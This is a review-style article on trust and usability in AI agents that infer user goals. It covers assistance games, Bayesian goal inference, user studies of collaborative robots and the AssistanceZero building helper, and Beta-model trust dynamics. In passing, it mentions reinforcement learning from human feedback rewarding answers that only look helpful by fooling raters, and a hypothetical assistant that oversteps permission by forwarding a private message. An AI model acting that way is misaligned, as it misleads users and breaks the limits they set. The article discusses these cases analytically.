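# Trust in AI agents that learn what their users want, and how usable people find them

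## Agents that learn what people want, and what it means to trust them

Some AI agents work without full instructions. They infer what a person wants from what the person does, then help accordingly. Robots that pass tools to a worker, computer partners in games, and language model assistants that remember how their user likes things done can all work this way. Whether people trust such an agent, and how easy they find it to work with, depends on more than its skill, because it can misjudge what they want and still perform the unwanted task well.

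*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple case, a building game modelled on the video game Minecraft. Its world has 11 by 10 by 10 cells, each holding one of ten kinds of block, including air. The player has the blueprint of a house, which the AI helper cannot see and has to guess from the blocks the player places. The team also tried the helper with real players. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible blueprints, too many to check one by one, but houses have a structure, and each block the player places helps narrow down the possibilities. The player marks the outline of the foundation, and the helper digs it out. If the helper makes the walls too high, the player breaks a single block and the helper removes the other surplus blocks. Digging a foundation requires hardly any knowledge of the blueprint, since the job is much the same for any house, but adding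 the final decorations requires a lot.

### What the agent has to work out

Goal inference means using a person's actions to estimate which of several goals they are pursuing. In the game, the goal is the blueprint. Preference learning means using a person's choices, corrections, demonstrations or answers to estimate how they weigh outcomes or ways of doing things. For example, a player might want the walls finished before anyone starts on the roof, or might care more about speed than neatness. The distinction is not sharp. Hoffman, Bhattacharjee and Nikolaidis (2023) left preference learning out of their review, *Inferring Human Intent and Predicting Human Action in Human–Robot Collaboration*, as a separate subfield, but they grant that it clearly involves inferring intentions. They also complain that roboticists use "goal" and "intention" for anything from a team strategy to the choice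 of an object.

Both tasks amount to estimating a reward function, a formula that scores outcomes. In the building game, the score depends on how many blocks someone still has to place or break to turn the current structure into the blueprint. An action that lowers this number by one earns +1, and an action that raises it by one earns −1. The agent doesn't know the blueprint, so it has to estimate the formula and use that estimate as its guide to what the person wants. Inverse reinforcement learning means working backwards from observed behaviour to the reward function that would explain it.

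One common estimation method is Bayesian. Suppose the helper considers only two blueprints, a low hut and a tower, and starts with even odds. The player then puts a block on the fifth layer. Say a tower builder would do this six times in ten at this point, and a hut builder one time in ten, by mistake. The helper multiplies each starting probability by how well that blueprint predicts the move, which gives 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 for the tower and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for the hut. The probability of the tower is now 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.05), or about 86%. Researchers usually assume that the person is noisily rational, choosing better options more often than worse ones but not always. Without this allowance for mistakes, a single misplaced block would rule out the hut for good. Hoffman and colleagues point out that the method is easy to interpret but sensitive to the starting odds and the modeller's other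 choices. The main alternative is to train a neural network to infer intentions directly from observations, which needs a lot of data about people, and good data of that kind are hard to collect.

### The assistance game

Estimating the goal is only half of the helper's problem, since it also has to decide what to do while it is still unsure. An assistance game is a model of the whole situation. Fern and colleagues introduced the idea in 2014 and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in 2016, each under a different name. In the version that Laidlaw and colleagues use, there are two players, a human H and an assistant R. At each step the world is in some state $s$, the human picks an action $a_H$, the assistant picks an action $a_R$, and both receive the same reward:

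$$R(s, a_H, a_R; \theta)$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for the reward parameters, meaning whatever information pins down the goal. In the building game $\theta$ is the blueprint. In a programming task it could be the set of tests that the finished code should pass. A random draw fixes $\theta$ at the start, and only the human sees it. The human therefore acts according to a rule $\pi_H(a_H \mid s, \theta)$, which depends on the state and the goal. The assistant's rule is $\pi_R(a_R \mid h)$, where $h$ is the history of states and actions so far, with no $\theta$ in it. The pair does well to the extent that it collects a high expected total reward,

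$$J(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{\,t-1} R(s_t, a_{H,t}, a_{R,t}; \theta)\right],$$

where $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Chatbots are usually trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the system's answers and training pushes it towards answers that rate well. Raters can be fooled, so this method can reward an answer that merely looks helpful. The advantage of an assistance game is that the score depends on the true $\theta$, not on what the person thinks of the help, so the assistant can't raise its score by fooling the person. Learning more about $\theta$ can also help it score higher, so a good assistant will sometimes ask questions or wait to act until it has seen more.

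These advantages rest on strong assumptions. Someone has to supply $\pi_H$, a model of how people act given their goals, and an assistant with a poor model may do badly with real people. Laidlaw and colleagues model a person who responds to the current state and the goal but ignores how the helper behaved earlier. Hoffman and colleagues, however, stress that real people adapt to whatever a robot does, so "any inference" about them will "expire quickly". Another assumption is that $\theta$ stays fixed throughout the game and that the person knows it from the start. That seems fine for a blueprint, but it is much less plausible for someone's taste in holidays, or for a person who finds out what they want by seeing a draft they dislike.

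### Which systems fit the description

*Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani, 2025) adopts a broad definition from earlier literature, in which an agent perceives its surroundings, makes decisions and acts with some autonomy towards a goal. This definition excludes scripted chatbots that cannot adapt.

Collaborative robots have the longest history of inferring what people want. A robot that welds car parts is a better partner if it can tell which stage of the assembly the team has reached and where the worker will put the next part, rather than waiting for a command each time. In a handover, the robot estimates where the person's hand is going or which object the person wants. In shared autonomy, a person steers a robot arm through a limited or clumsy control, perhaps because of a disability, and the robot works out which object the person is trying to reach.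 Game partners such as the building helper also infer people's goals, but in a simulated world where researchers can define the goal exactly and check every guess against it.

Language-model assistants infer a user's preferences over weeks and months. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) describes assistants such as OpenClaw changing from tools for single tasks into persistent personal agents that handle a user's messages, files and schedules. These assistants store what they learn about the user in a memory. In *Deep Personalization* (2026), which concerns a desktop assistant, the memory is a list of short rules about one person, each of the form "when X, do/don't Y", and a language model adds, rewrites and deletes rules as evidence comes in. The assistants in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) store a number for each dimension of a user's preferences, recording how strongly the user tends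 to weigh it.

Several of these assistants are also proactive agents, which offer or give help without being asked. The design in *PASK* (2026) combines a continuous stream of signals with a profile of the user to detect unstated needs. The assistant in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* uses the user's current activity, recent exchanges and cues such as time and place to decide at each possible moment whether to step in. An assistant that holds a wrong rule about its user might act on it for months, whereas a robot that misreads a reaching hand will usually detect the mistake within seconds.

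### Trust and trustworthiness

Researchers on trust in machines still use a definition that management scholars wrote for people at work. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another ...". The first party expects the other to do something important, and is willing to be vulnerable whether or not they can monitor or control the other. Trust in this sense requires risk, so the first party must have something at stake.

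The definition distinguishes trust from predictability and cooperation. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, and for that reason nobody trusts him with bad news. People can also cooperate without trust if an outside control protects them. By the same reasoning, a user who rereads every message before the assistant sends it is working with the assistant but doesn't trust it much.

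Mayer and colleagues name three qualities that lead one person to trust another. Ability is competence within a domain, and it doesn't necessarily carry over to other domains. A good analyst, for example, may be the wrong person to send to an important client. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any selfish motive. Integrity is following principles that the trusting person finds acceptable. Their example is a young employee choosing a mentor. A skilled and honest mentor with no attachment to the employee might still pass on a confession of mistakes if that helped the company, and a devoted mentor who doesn't know how the company works could do real damage. People also differ in how willing they are to trust others in general, which matters most before they know anything about the other party.

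In this model, ability, benevolence and integrity are causes of trust, not trust itself. Later writers often miss this distinction. Alipour and colleagues, for instance, present the 1995 definition as a combination of beliefs about the three. The model also concerns these qualities as a person perceives them, whereas trustworthiness in the plain sense is how far the agent actually deserves to be depended on. A person can greatly overestimate or underestimate an agent's ability.

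It is less clear what benevolence could mean in a machine. Mayer and colleagues limited their definition of trust to parties that people perceive as acting of their own will. In *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review that became a standard reference, Lee and See argue that automation has no intentions but embodies those of its designers. They add that people may still attribute motives to it as it becomes more sophisticated and takes on human traits such as speech. They replace ability, integrity and benevolence with three roughly corresponding kinds of information about a machine. Performance is what it does and how reliably, process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation, and purpose is why its designers built it. An assistance game defines purpose unusually precisely, because the agent's only reward is the person's. A commercial product offers no such guarantee, so its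 user has good reason to ask whom the company built it to serve.

### From trust to reliance

Lee and See define trust slightly differently, as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. In their account, this attitude comes before any willingness to act. Their disagreement with Mayer and colleagues is fairly small, and a working definition can cover most of the common ground: trust is a person's willingness to depend on an agent when something is at stake and the outcome is uncertain. The distinction between trust and reliance, which is what the person actually does with the agent, matters more. An operator may trust a machine and still leave it off because there is no time to engage it or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Researchers therefore can't infer trust from behaviour alone, so they also use questionnaires.

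Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, distinguish two forms of reliance: delegation, where a person lets the AI act without seeing its output first, and adoption, where the person sees a suggestion and then decides whether to use it. For example, letting an assistant answer emails overnight is delegation, while choosing one of its drafts is adoption. Delegation requires more trust because the person gives up the chance to catch a mistake. A person can also rely on an agent by leaving it unchecked.

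Trust is calibrated when it matches the agent's trustworthiness. Lee and See call trust that exceeds what the system can do overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. Overtrust tends to produce misuse and distrust tends to produce disuse, terms that Parasuraman and Riley defined in a 1997 paper on automation. Misuse is overreliance, which leads people to stop monitoring properly. Disuse is neglect or underuse of automation, and false alarms are a common cause. Lee and See's example of misuse is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew failed to step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit. Parasuraman and Riley add a third failure, abuse, in which designers and managers automate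 a function without regard for how it affects the people who have to work with it.

A person's overall trust in a system can be about right even when it is wrong for a particular function or moment. Lee and See therefore also ask whether a person trusts each function as much as it deserves (functional specificity) and whether trust follows changes in the system's capability from moment to moment (temporal specificity). A sensible player, for example, would let the building helper dig the foundation at once but watch it closely when it started on the decorations.

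### What changes when the agent learns

Most of these ideas come from work on autopilots, process controllers and similar machines, whose makers largely settle how they behave before anyone uses them. A learning agent changes with use, so the level of trust that suited it last month may be wrong today. This makes temporal specificity a basic requirement rather than a refinement. Reputation also becomes a weaker guide, because two copies of the same assistant can deserve quite different amounts of trust after half a year if one has learned its user's habits well and the other hasn't. An assistant can also become less accurate over time, for example when its user changes jobs.

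A second difference is that a learning agent can be wrong about what the user wants. The Royal Majesty's crew knew where they wanted to go, and the machine failed to take them there. A learning agent can fail in that way too, but it can also build a sound wall where the player wanted a window. *Why Bother Me Again?* identifies two sources of such errors in personal assistants: applying a preference outside the context it belongs to (for example, a user may allow more independence in private matters than at work) and failing to update it after the person has changed. Both lead the agent to repeat the same error. These errors are also harder for outsiders to catch than a collapsed wall, because often only the user can tell that the agent has misunderstood. A skilled agent can still make them, and a fast one will build more of the wrong thing before anyone stops it.

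The user is also the agent's teacher. When the player breaks one block of a wall that is too high, the player is both repairing the wall and teaching the agent. So the agent's trustworthiness depends partly on how the user behaves, which was hardly true of an autopilot. This could make miscalibrated trust self-reinforcing. When a user trusts the agent too much and lets errors pass, the agent may learn that those errors were acceptable. A user who trusts it too little and stops delegating gives it fewer chances to be corrected. How strong these effects are in practice is an empirical question.

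Learning also weakens a contrast that Lee and See drew between people and machines. When two people trust each other, each is aware of the other's behaviour and intentions and knows that the other is forming a view of them, but Lee and See saw no such symmetry with automation. An agent that models its user restores some of this symmetry. For example, the review by Hoffman and colleagues includes robots that try to estimate how much a person trusts them. People who know that an agent is drawing conclusions from their actions may start to act with that in mind.

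Teaching an agent takes time and attention, so it affects usability as well as trust. *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines usability as the extent to which particular users can reach particular goals with a system effectively, efficiently and with satisfaction in a particular context. Usability is therefore an outcome of use rather than a fixed property of the product, and the same agent can be highly usable for someone whose habits it already knows but tiresome for someone who has to keep correcting it.

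## How well the agent guesses the goal, and how people rate it

People can see what an agent does, but not its guess about their goal, and a wrong guess that lasts half a second may never affect its actions. People's opinion of an agent can therefore differ from its accuracy, so a good experiment measures both. Several of the clearest experiments use Bayesian inference, the math of which also helps explain when wrong guesses occur and how long they last.

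### From steps to a guess

Picture a worker at the middle of a long bench, with a drill at the left end and a box of screws at the right. The worker needs both, and a robot can fetch one of them if it can tell which one the worker is going for. The robot starts with a prior, which is a probability for each goal before the worker has moved, here 0.5 each. It also needs a likelihood, the probability of a particular step if a particular goal were the true one. In the earlier example of the hut and the tower, the likelihoods were simply made up. The noisily rational model supplies a formula for them:

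$$P(\text{step} \mid g) \propto \exp(\beta\, V_g(\text{step}))$$

Here $V_g$ is the value of the step to someone whose goal is $g$, and $\beta$ sets how reliably people choose the better step. The sign $\propto$ means the robot still has to rescale the results to add up to 1 over the steps the person could take.

Let $\beta = 1$, and let a step towards the goal be worth 1 and a step away from it 0. A worker who wants the drill then steps left with probability $e^1/(e^1 + e^0)$, or about 0.73, and right with probability 0.27. These probabilities are swapped for a worker who wants the screws. If the worker steps left, the robot multiplies each prior by the matching likelihood, 0.5 × 0.73 for the drill and 0.5 × 0.27 for the screws, and rescales the results to sum to 1. This gives a posterior of 0.73 for the drill, which becomes the prior for the next step. Each further step left multiplies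 the odds on the drill by $e$, about 2.7.

| Steps taken | Belief in the drill, direct walk | Belief in the drill, first step curves away |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.73 |

One step the wrong way, perhaps to get around a chair, sets the robot back by two steps, because the next step only cancels it. After three steps, the robot is no surer of the goal than after one direct step. A larger $\beta$ speeds up learning from a direct walk but also makes a wrong step more misleading. With $\beta = 2$, belief in the drill reaches 0.88 after one direct step but falls to 0.12 after one wrong step. With $\beta = 0$, every step is equally likely whatever the goal, so the robot learns nothing.

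The same update can combine several kinds of evidence. Hoffman and colleagues describe an assistive robot that uses both the person's nonverbal actions and their distance from each object.

The robot replans after each update. It can treat the most probable goal as certain, in which case a belief of 0.51 and a belief of 0.95 lead to the same action. Or it can score each action against every possible goal, weighted by probability, which takes more computation but lets the robot hold back when it is unsure. The first of the two user studies below used the simpler method, and the building helper uses the probability-weighted one.

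### A robot that was wrong a quarter of the time

In *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Liu, Hamrick and colleagues (2016) tested how much wrong guesses matter to people. They recruited 234 people online and analysed data from 196, after excluding those who failed attention checks and a few whose sessions had a technical error. Each participant moved an avatar around a screen by clicking on tasks, while a virtual robot moved at the same time. Either could complete some tasks alone, but other tasks needed both, and whoever arrived first at a joint task had to wait for the other. The aim was to clear each layout of five or six tasks as fast as possible.

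Every participant worked with three robots of different colours. The fixed robot made a plan at the start and kept to it unless the plan became impossible. The reactive robot replanned each time the person reached a task. The predictive robot replanned while the person was still on the way. For half the participants, the predictive robot had perfect inference, meaning it received the person's choice from the program at the moment of the click. For the other half, it used Bayesian inference on the avatar's movement. It took the most probable task as the person's next one, then calculated the fastest way to share out the rest, assuming the person would follow the best joint plan from there.

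An avatar that walked in straight lines would have revealed its goal almost at once, so the team made it swerve to one side before curving back towards its target, much as in the right-hand column above. The Bayesian robot's top guess was wrong about 27% of the time, from 15% in the easiest layout to 41% in the hardest.

| Comparison | Time saved per round | Difference in rating (7-point scale) |
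|---|---|---|
| Reactive over fixed | 0.52 s | 0.72 |
| Bayesian over reactive | 0.47 s | 0.91 |
| Perfect over reactive | 0.69 s | 1.44 |
| Perfect over Bayesian | 0.34 s | 0.36 |

Each rating is the average of a participant's answers to questions about fluency, the robot's contribution, trust, its capability, and how well it perceived the person's goals. Participants rated the Bayesian robot almost a point higher than the reactive one, even though its guess was wrong more than a quarter of the time. A robot with perfect inference scored only about a third of a point higher than the Bayesian one. When participants ranked the three robots at the end, the type of inference made no significant difference.

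The last line of the table doesn't equal the difference between the two lines above it (1.44 − 0.91 = 0.53), because different people worked with the perfect and the Bayesian robots. The figures imply that people who had worked with the perfect robot rated the reactive one about 0.17 points lower than the other group did, and they also chose it as their favourite less often. The reactive robot was the same in both groups, so ratings probably depend partly on the contrast with whatever else the person has just tried.

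Trust ratings followed the same pattern as the other ratings. One trust item asked whether the participant trusted the robot to "do the right thing at the right time", and the other asked whether the robot was trustworthy. The team found no sign that adaptivity or type of inference affected one group of questions more than another. Wrong guesses apparently did not lower trust more than they lowered other ratings. People may also have formed one overall opinion of each robot and applied it to all five groups of questions.

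### Why the errors cost so little

Liu and colleagues were surprised by how small the loss was. They don't explain it directly, but they argue that quick replanning limited the harm from a different weakness, the robot's unrealistic assumption that the person would follow the best joint plan. Quick replanning probably also limited the harm from wrong guesses, because the robot updates its guess at every step and keeps a wrong one only until the person's movement contradicts it. The avatar swerved at the start of each walk and then corrected its course, so most of the errors were probably early and brief.

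Guessing right 73% of the time was a big improvement on the reactive robot, which had no information about where the person was going while they were walking. The count of clashes, in which the person and robot completed the same one-person task at the same moment, shows this fairly directly. Clashes occurred 18.1% of the time with the fixed robot, 14.6% with the reactive one, 8.6% with the Bayesian one and 1.5% with the perfect one. People could see a clash but not a wrong guess that the robot corrected before it arrived anywhere.

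Even an uncorrected error did little harm in this game. Every task on the screen needed doing, so a robot that misread the person usually still did something useful. The Bayesian robot completed slightly more one-person tasks than the perfect one, 1.7 more out of 39 over the whole experiment. The team speculates that wrong guesses sent it to other tasks that were still open. Participants also had little money at stake. They earned $1.20 for about 15 minutes plus a bonus of at most $1.35, and a perfect round was worth three cents.

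This suggests that the result should fail when an error can't be undone, such as when a robot cuts a board to the wrong length or an assistant sends a mistaken email. Quick correction also needs a steady flow of evidence about the goal. A walking person provides some at every step, but someone who leaves an assistant to work alone during a meeting provides none. Some errors can also persist, such as a wrong rule in an assistant's memory. In construction-style tasks with a robot, *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) reports that people became less willing to give the robot more work after as few as two errors. The robot had failed at the task rather than misread the goal, but people could see the errors.

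One limit of the set-up is that participants chose the goals but didn't control the avatar's path, so the team decided how misleading its movement would be. Real people might swerve less or change their minds halfway, which the avatar never did. Liu and colleagues also doubt that adaptation always helps. They cite manufacturing work with schedules fixed in advance, where people preferred a robot that took the lead and gave instructions.

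### Feeling understood and getting more done

In that experiment the robots that inferred goals were also faster, so it can't show whether people liked them better for the inference or for the speed. *Towards Proactive Safe Human-Robot Collaborations via Data-Efficient Conditional Behavior Prediction* (Pandya, Wang and colleagues, 2023) separated the two, partly by accident. Its 21 participants collected diamonds on a screen by moving a hand in front of a camera, while a virtual robot collected them too. The naive robot went for the nearest diamond and ignored the person. The reactive robot inferred which diamond the person wanted and took the nearest of the others. The proactive robot also estimated how its own choice would change the person's. When the person seemed undecided, it tried to steer them towards an efficient split, and otherwise it kept out of their way.

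| | Naive | Reactive | Proactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamonds collected by the team | 18.9 | 15.2 | 17.1 |
| Hesitation before reaching (seconds) | 0.95 | 1.2 | 0.87 |
| "Accounted for" my choice (1 to 5) | 2.1 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| I often changed my choice because of it (1 to 5) | 3.7 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Ranked first | 19% | 33% | 47% |

The robot that ignored people produced the best team score, which the researchers hadn't expected. Its behaviour was probably easy to predict, so people gave way and got on with the job. However, they noticed that they were the ones adapting, and only four of the 21 ranked it first. Both robots that inferred goals were rated much higher on accounting for the person's choice. People evidently care about being understood even when it doesn't get them more diamonds. The evidence isn't overwhelming, since 47% is ten people, and participants found the three robots about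 equally easy to collaborate with.

Ignoring the person worked here but failed for Liu and colleagues' fixed robot. One likely reason is that anyone can work out the rule "go to the nearest diamond" from the screen, whereas the fixed robot followed a plan that people couldn't see and that assumed they would do their part. The earlier game also had joint tasks, where a robot with an outdated plan could end up waiting. If this is right, accurate inference is most valuable where people can't easily predict the agent and work around it.

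A more recent study with a physical task indicates what kind of judgement is at stake. The robot in *Intent-Handover* (2025) picks out an object from what a person says they want to do, and grasps it in a way that takes account of the part the person will need to hold or use. When the researchers removed that last ability, participants rated the robot as less competent and less reliable, but their ratings of its benevolence didn't change. In the terms of Mayer and colleagues, a robot that hands over a tool awkwardly loses credit for ability, while people still give it credit for meaning well. Researchers who ask only whether a robot is caring or friendly could miss a failure to understand the person. (Warmth has its own effects on ratings, which come later.)

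### Guessing a whole house

A robot choosing among half a dozen tasks can update a probability for each one, but the building helper of Laidlaw and colleagues has $10^{400}$ possible blueprints, too many for this approach. The team first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method in which a network learns from reward alone what to do. Early in training, most of the helper's blocks were wrong and reduced its reward, so it learned to build almost nothing. Even after several adjustments, it contributed only about 7% of the house in simulation. The team thinks PPO struggled because it had to learn both what the goal is and how to act on it from a very noisy signal.

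AssistanceZero, the algorithm after which they named their paper, separates the two. It extends AlphaZero, a program that taught itself to play Go and chess at a superhuman level. One part of its neural network estimates the blueprint cell by cell, giving each of the ten block types a probability at every location. Another part predicts the player's next action. A planner then simulates possible sequences of moves and scores each one by averaging over the blueprints that might be the true one:

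$$\hat{R}(h, a_H, a_R) = \sum_{\theta} R(s, a_H, a_R; \theta)\, \hat{p}(\theta \mid h')$$

The term $\hat{p}(\theta \mid h')$ is the network's estimate of the probability of blueprint $\theta$, given the history $h'$, which includes the latest moves. It corresponds to the posterior in the drill example, but the network learns to approximate the posterior from simulated games instead of calculating it with Bayes' rule.

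The helper earns +1 for placing a correct block and −1 for a wrong one. If an empty cell has a 70% chance of being stone in the blueprint, placing stone there earns an average of 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4. At 40%, the average would be −0.2. Based on the immediate reward alone, the helper should place a block when it is more than 50% sure and otherwise leave the cell alone. The planner also considers later moves, including what the player is likely to do next. With this design, the helper built 27% of the house in simulation, and the simulated player needed 158 actions instead of 200.

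These results depend on how well the simulated player matches real ones, and the noisily rational model matched them poorly. The team trained two simulated players to maximise reward, one of them with enough randomness to make it approximately noisily rational. After three minutes, both had finished about 80% of a house, while real people had finished 25%. They also predicted people's next actions poorly, and the helpers trained alongside them performed worst when the team paired them with other simulated players. The best helpers came from simulated players that combined imitation of recorded human games with planning. The formula in the drill example probably describes a short walk along a bench well enough, but it is much worse at describing someone building a house, who pauses, makes mistakes and does things in an order that no reward function determines.

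Laidlaw and colleagues then tested the helper with 16 participants, each with a different house, as their appendix describes. After a practice round, each participant built their house four more times, in varying order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with a helper trained by imitation, and with an experienced human player. The researchers told participants nothing about the helpers. None of the helpers, including the human one, could see the blueprint or had seen the house before.

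Participants rated helpfulness on a 5-point scale, giving the imitation-trained helper 1.7 on average, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human expert 4.0, with 90% confidence intervals of about ±0.3 to ±0.5. The expert's score is a useful benchmark because the expert had to guess the house from the same evidence. AssistanceZero's rating closed somewhat more than half of the gap between the imitation-trained helper and the expert. Participants also needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

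The helpers differed in more than goal inference, so this result doesn't prove that better goal inference makes a helper more helpful. The imitation-trained helper, which had learned to copy a human assistant, built only about 3% of the house in simulation. Participants were comparing a helper that did a fair amount of work with one that did almost none. Some of the difference must come from planning and from the amount of work done, and the study doesn't measure how much comes from knowing the goal.

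The free comments are more informative about inference. Participants were impressed that AssistanceZero learned from corrections, for instance by clearing away several wrong blocks after a participant had broken one or two. Each of these episodes began with a mistake, but as in the 2016 experiment, people tolerated a wrong guess when the agent recovered quickly. Here the recovery itself seems to have improved their opinion of the agent. The study had no condition in which the helper made the same mistakes without learning from them, so the size of this effect is unknown.

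Participants answered ten questions, including whether they agreed that "the assistant understood my intentions", whether the assistant could predict the house well, and whether they could predict the assistant. None of the questions was about trust, and a helpfulness score of 3.1 doesn't measure whether participants would have let the assistant finish the roof unsupervised.

### Is there a level of accuracy that is good enough?

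None of these experiments gives one. Liu and colleagues compared only two kinds of inference, one perfect and one about 73% correct. Accuracy also varied a lot between their layouts, but participants rated each robot only once, after seeing it in all of them, so the ratings can't be matched to levels of accuracy. The AssistanceZero study compared whole systems, and *Intent-Handover* switched one ability on or off.

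Other recent work finds an effect in the same direction. A survey of earlier studies in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds that people generally regard robots that reason about human beliefs as more helpful, and one 2025 study it covers found that people also regard them as more trustworthy. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), a browser agent asked for input only when a model predicted that the user was likely to step in. Users rated it 36.8% higher on average than an earlier agent that kept confirming its steps. That figure is preliminary, and practice may explain some of the increase because the users had rated the earlier agent in a previous session. Neither source shows how ratings change as inference gets gradually better or worse, and no other user study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested this with set levels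 of accuracy.

People's impression of an agent's accuracy depends on more than how accurate it is. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), 210 participants, about 42 in each of five conditions, judged an AI that was working with a partner. Those in the "generic" condition put the AI's likelihood of being correct at 77.6 out of 100, and those in the "visible board" condition put it at 53.7, although both groups thought it sounded about equally confident. The "generic" group also gave it a higher score for understanding its partner, 4.08 out of 5 against 3.30. Presumably people who could see the board were better able to check whether the AI was right. Expectations probably matter too. Before the ten participants in *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation* (2025) had worked with its robot, they generally trusted it with simple tasks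 but expected much less of its ability to read their intentions. When people expect so little, an agent may not need to be very accurate to impress them.

A direct test wouldn't be hard to build. Researchers could give a robot with perfect inference the wrong goal at set rates, such as 0, 10, 20 and 40% of the time, and vary the consequences of each error for the person. The results would almost certainly depend on those consequences. If a correct guess saves a minute and a wrong one wastes a minute, help breaks even at 50% accuracy, as with the single block above. If a wrong guess wastes nine minutes, help breaks even at 90%, and people may well want higher accuracy than that before they trust the agent. The pattern of errors should also matter. A robot that is wrong for the first quarter of every walk and a robot that gets every fourth task completely wrong both have an error rate of about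 25%, but only the second would regularly turn up in the wrong place.

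## How trust changes while the agent learns and makes mistakes

Most of the ratings so far were collected at the end of a session, so they can't show how trust changed during it. Two people may both give a robot 5 out of 7, one after gaining confidence all afternoon and the other after losing it. This matters more with an agent that learns, because it usually makes more mistakes early on than later. Several research groups have therefore modelled how trust changes after each success or failure.

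### Trust as a running count

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, represent a person's trust with a Beta distribution, a standard way of describing uncertainty about a number between 0 and 1. Its shape depends on two positive numbers, $\alpha$ for good experiences with the agent and $\beta$ for bad ones (unrelated to the $\beta$ in the drill example). The predicted level of trust is the mean:

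$$\text{trust} = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \beta}$$

Each success adds a fixed amount $v_s$ to $\alpha$, and each failure adds a fixed amount $v_f$ to $\beta$. The starting values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stand for the person's trust before the agent has done anything. All four numbers differ from person to person, and the program estimates them from trust reports the person gives along the way.

For example, a person might start with $\alpha = \beta = 2$ and count a failure twice as much as a success, so that $v_s = 1$ and $v_f = 2$.

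| Event | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Three successes | 5 | 2 | 0.71 |
| One failure | 5 | 4 | 0.56 |
| Five more successes | 10 | 4 | 0.71 |

One failure cancels about three quarters of the trust gained from three successes, and the agent then needs five successes to regain the lost trust. This is partly because failures weigh more and partly because each new event changes trust less as the count grows. Someone with $\alpha = 50$ and $\beta = 20$ also has trust of 0.71, but the same failure would lower it only to 0.69.

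If the agent succeeds a constant share $r$ of the time, trust eventually settles at

$$\frac{r\,v_s}{r\,v_s + (1-r)\,v_f}$$

With the numbers above, an agent that is right 90% of the time ends up with trust of 0.82, and one that is right 70% of the time with 0.54. Trust settles at exactly $r$ only if successes and failures weigh the same. The lower trust of the person in the example may still be appropriate, because a failure may harm them more than a success helps them.

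Guo and Yang tested the model on existing data from 39 people, who steered four simulated drones while checking the drones' images for threats. The drones' own threat detection was right 70, 80 or 90% of the time, and people reported their trust after each of 100 trials. The model received the first ten reports and then one in every ten. Its typical error was 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.10 and 0.14 for two earlier models. For most people, failures did change trust more than successes.

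### What the count leaves out

Guo and Yang point out that their model assumes an agent of constant ability, which a learning agent doesn't have. Suppose an agent gets five of its first ten tasks wrong and the next twenty right. The trust of the person in the example would be 0.37 after the first ten tasks and still only 0.69 after all thirty, because the model never discounts the early failures. Someone who knows that the agent has learned since then would have good reason to discount them. The model is equally slow to lower trust. After 50 successes in a row, trust is 0.96. If the user then changes jobs and the assistant gets the next five tasks wrong, the model still puts trust at 0.81, although the assistant's old habits may now be useless. Real people might react faster than this in both cases, but data from agents of constant ability can't show whether they do.

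The model also treats all failures alike. Dropping a plastic bottle adds the same $v_f$ as breaking an heirloom or overstepping the user's permission, though overstepping may damage trust in a different way from incompetence. The model does not account for why the agent failed or whether it explained itself. Enough successes will make up for any failure in the model, but a person whose assistant forwarded a private message to a client may never use it for email again, however well it handles their calendar.

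### Not everyone's trust follows the count

In *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2022) applied the model to a drone that gives advice. Forty-five participants searched 100 simulated houses for threats. Before each one, the drone recommended either going straight in or sending an armoured vehicle first, which took about ten seconds but prevented injury. The researchers counted a recommendation as a success if following it turned out better in that house than ignoring it. Recommending the vehicle for a house with no threat therefore counted as a failure, even when it had been a sensible precaution. Participants' trust often rose and fell with these outcomes. This is a problem for any agent that acts on probabilities, because a well-judged guess can still turn out wrong and reduce trust in the agent.

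The team sorted participants into three groups, which Guo and Yang had also found in their data:

- *Bayesian decision makers* had fairly high trust that followed the model closely.
- *Oscillators* changed their trust quickly and were hard to predict.
- *Disbelievers* had low trust almost regardless of what the drone did. In Guo and Yang's data, four of the 39 people reported very low trust nearly all the time.

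Disbelievers had lower expectations of automation before they started, and they were less extroverted than oscillators. Oscillators finished the task more frustrated than Bayesian decision makers. The personality results are tentative because they come from a small sample and many comparisons. The group names can also mislead. The researchers grouped people by their average trust and by how badly the model predicted them, so a "Bayesian decision maker" is partly someone the model fits well. Still, the groups suggest that a gentle rise in average trust across a sample may combine people who are responding to the agent's record with others who made up their minds before the task began.

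### When trust recovers and when it doesn't

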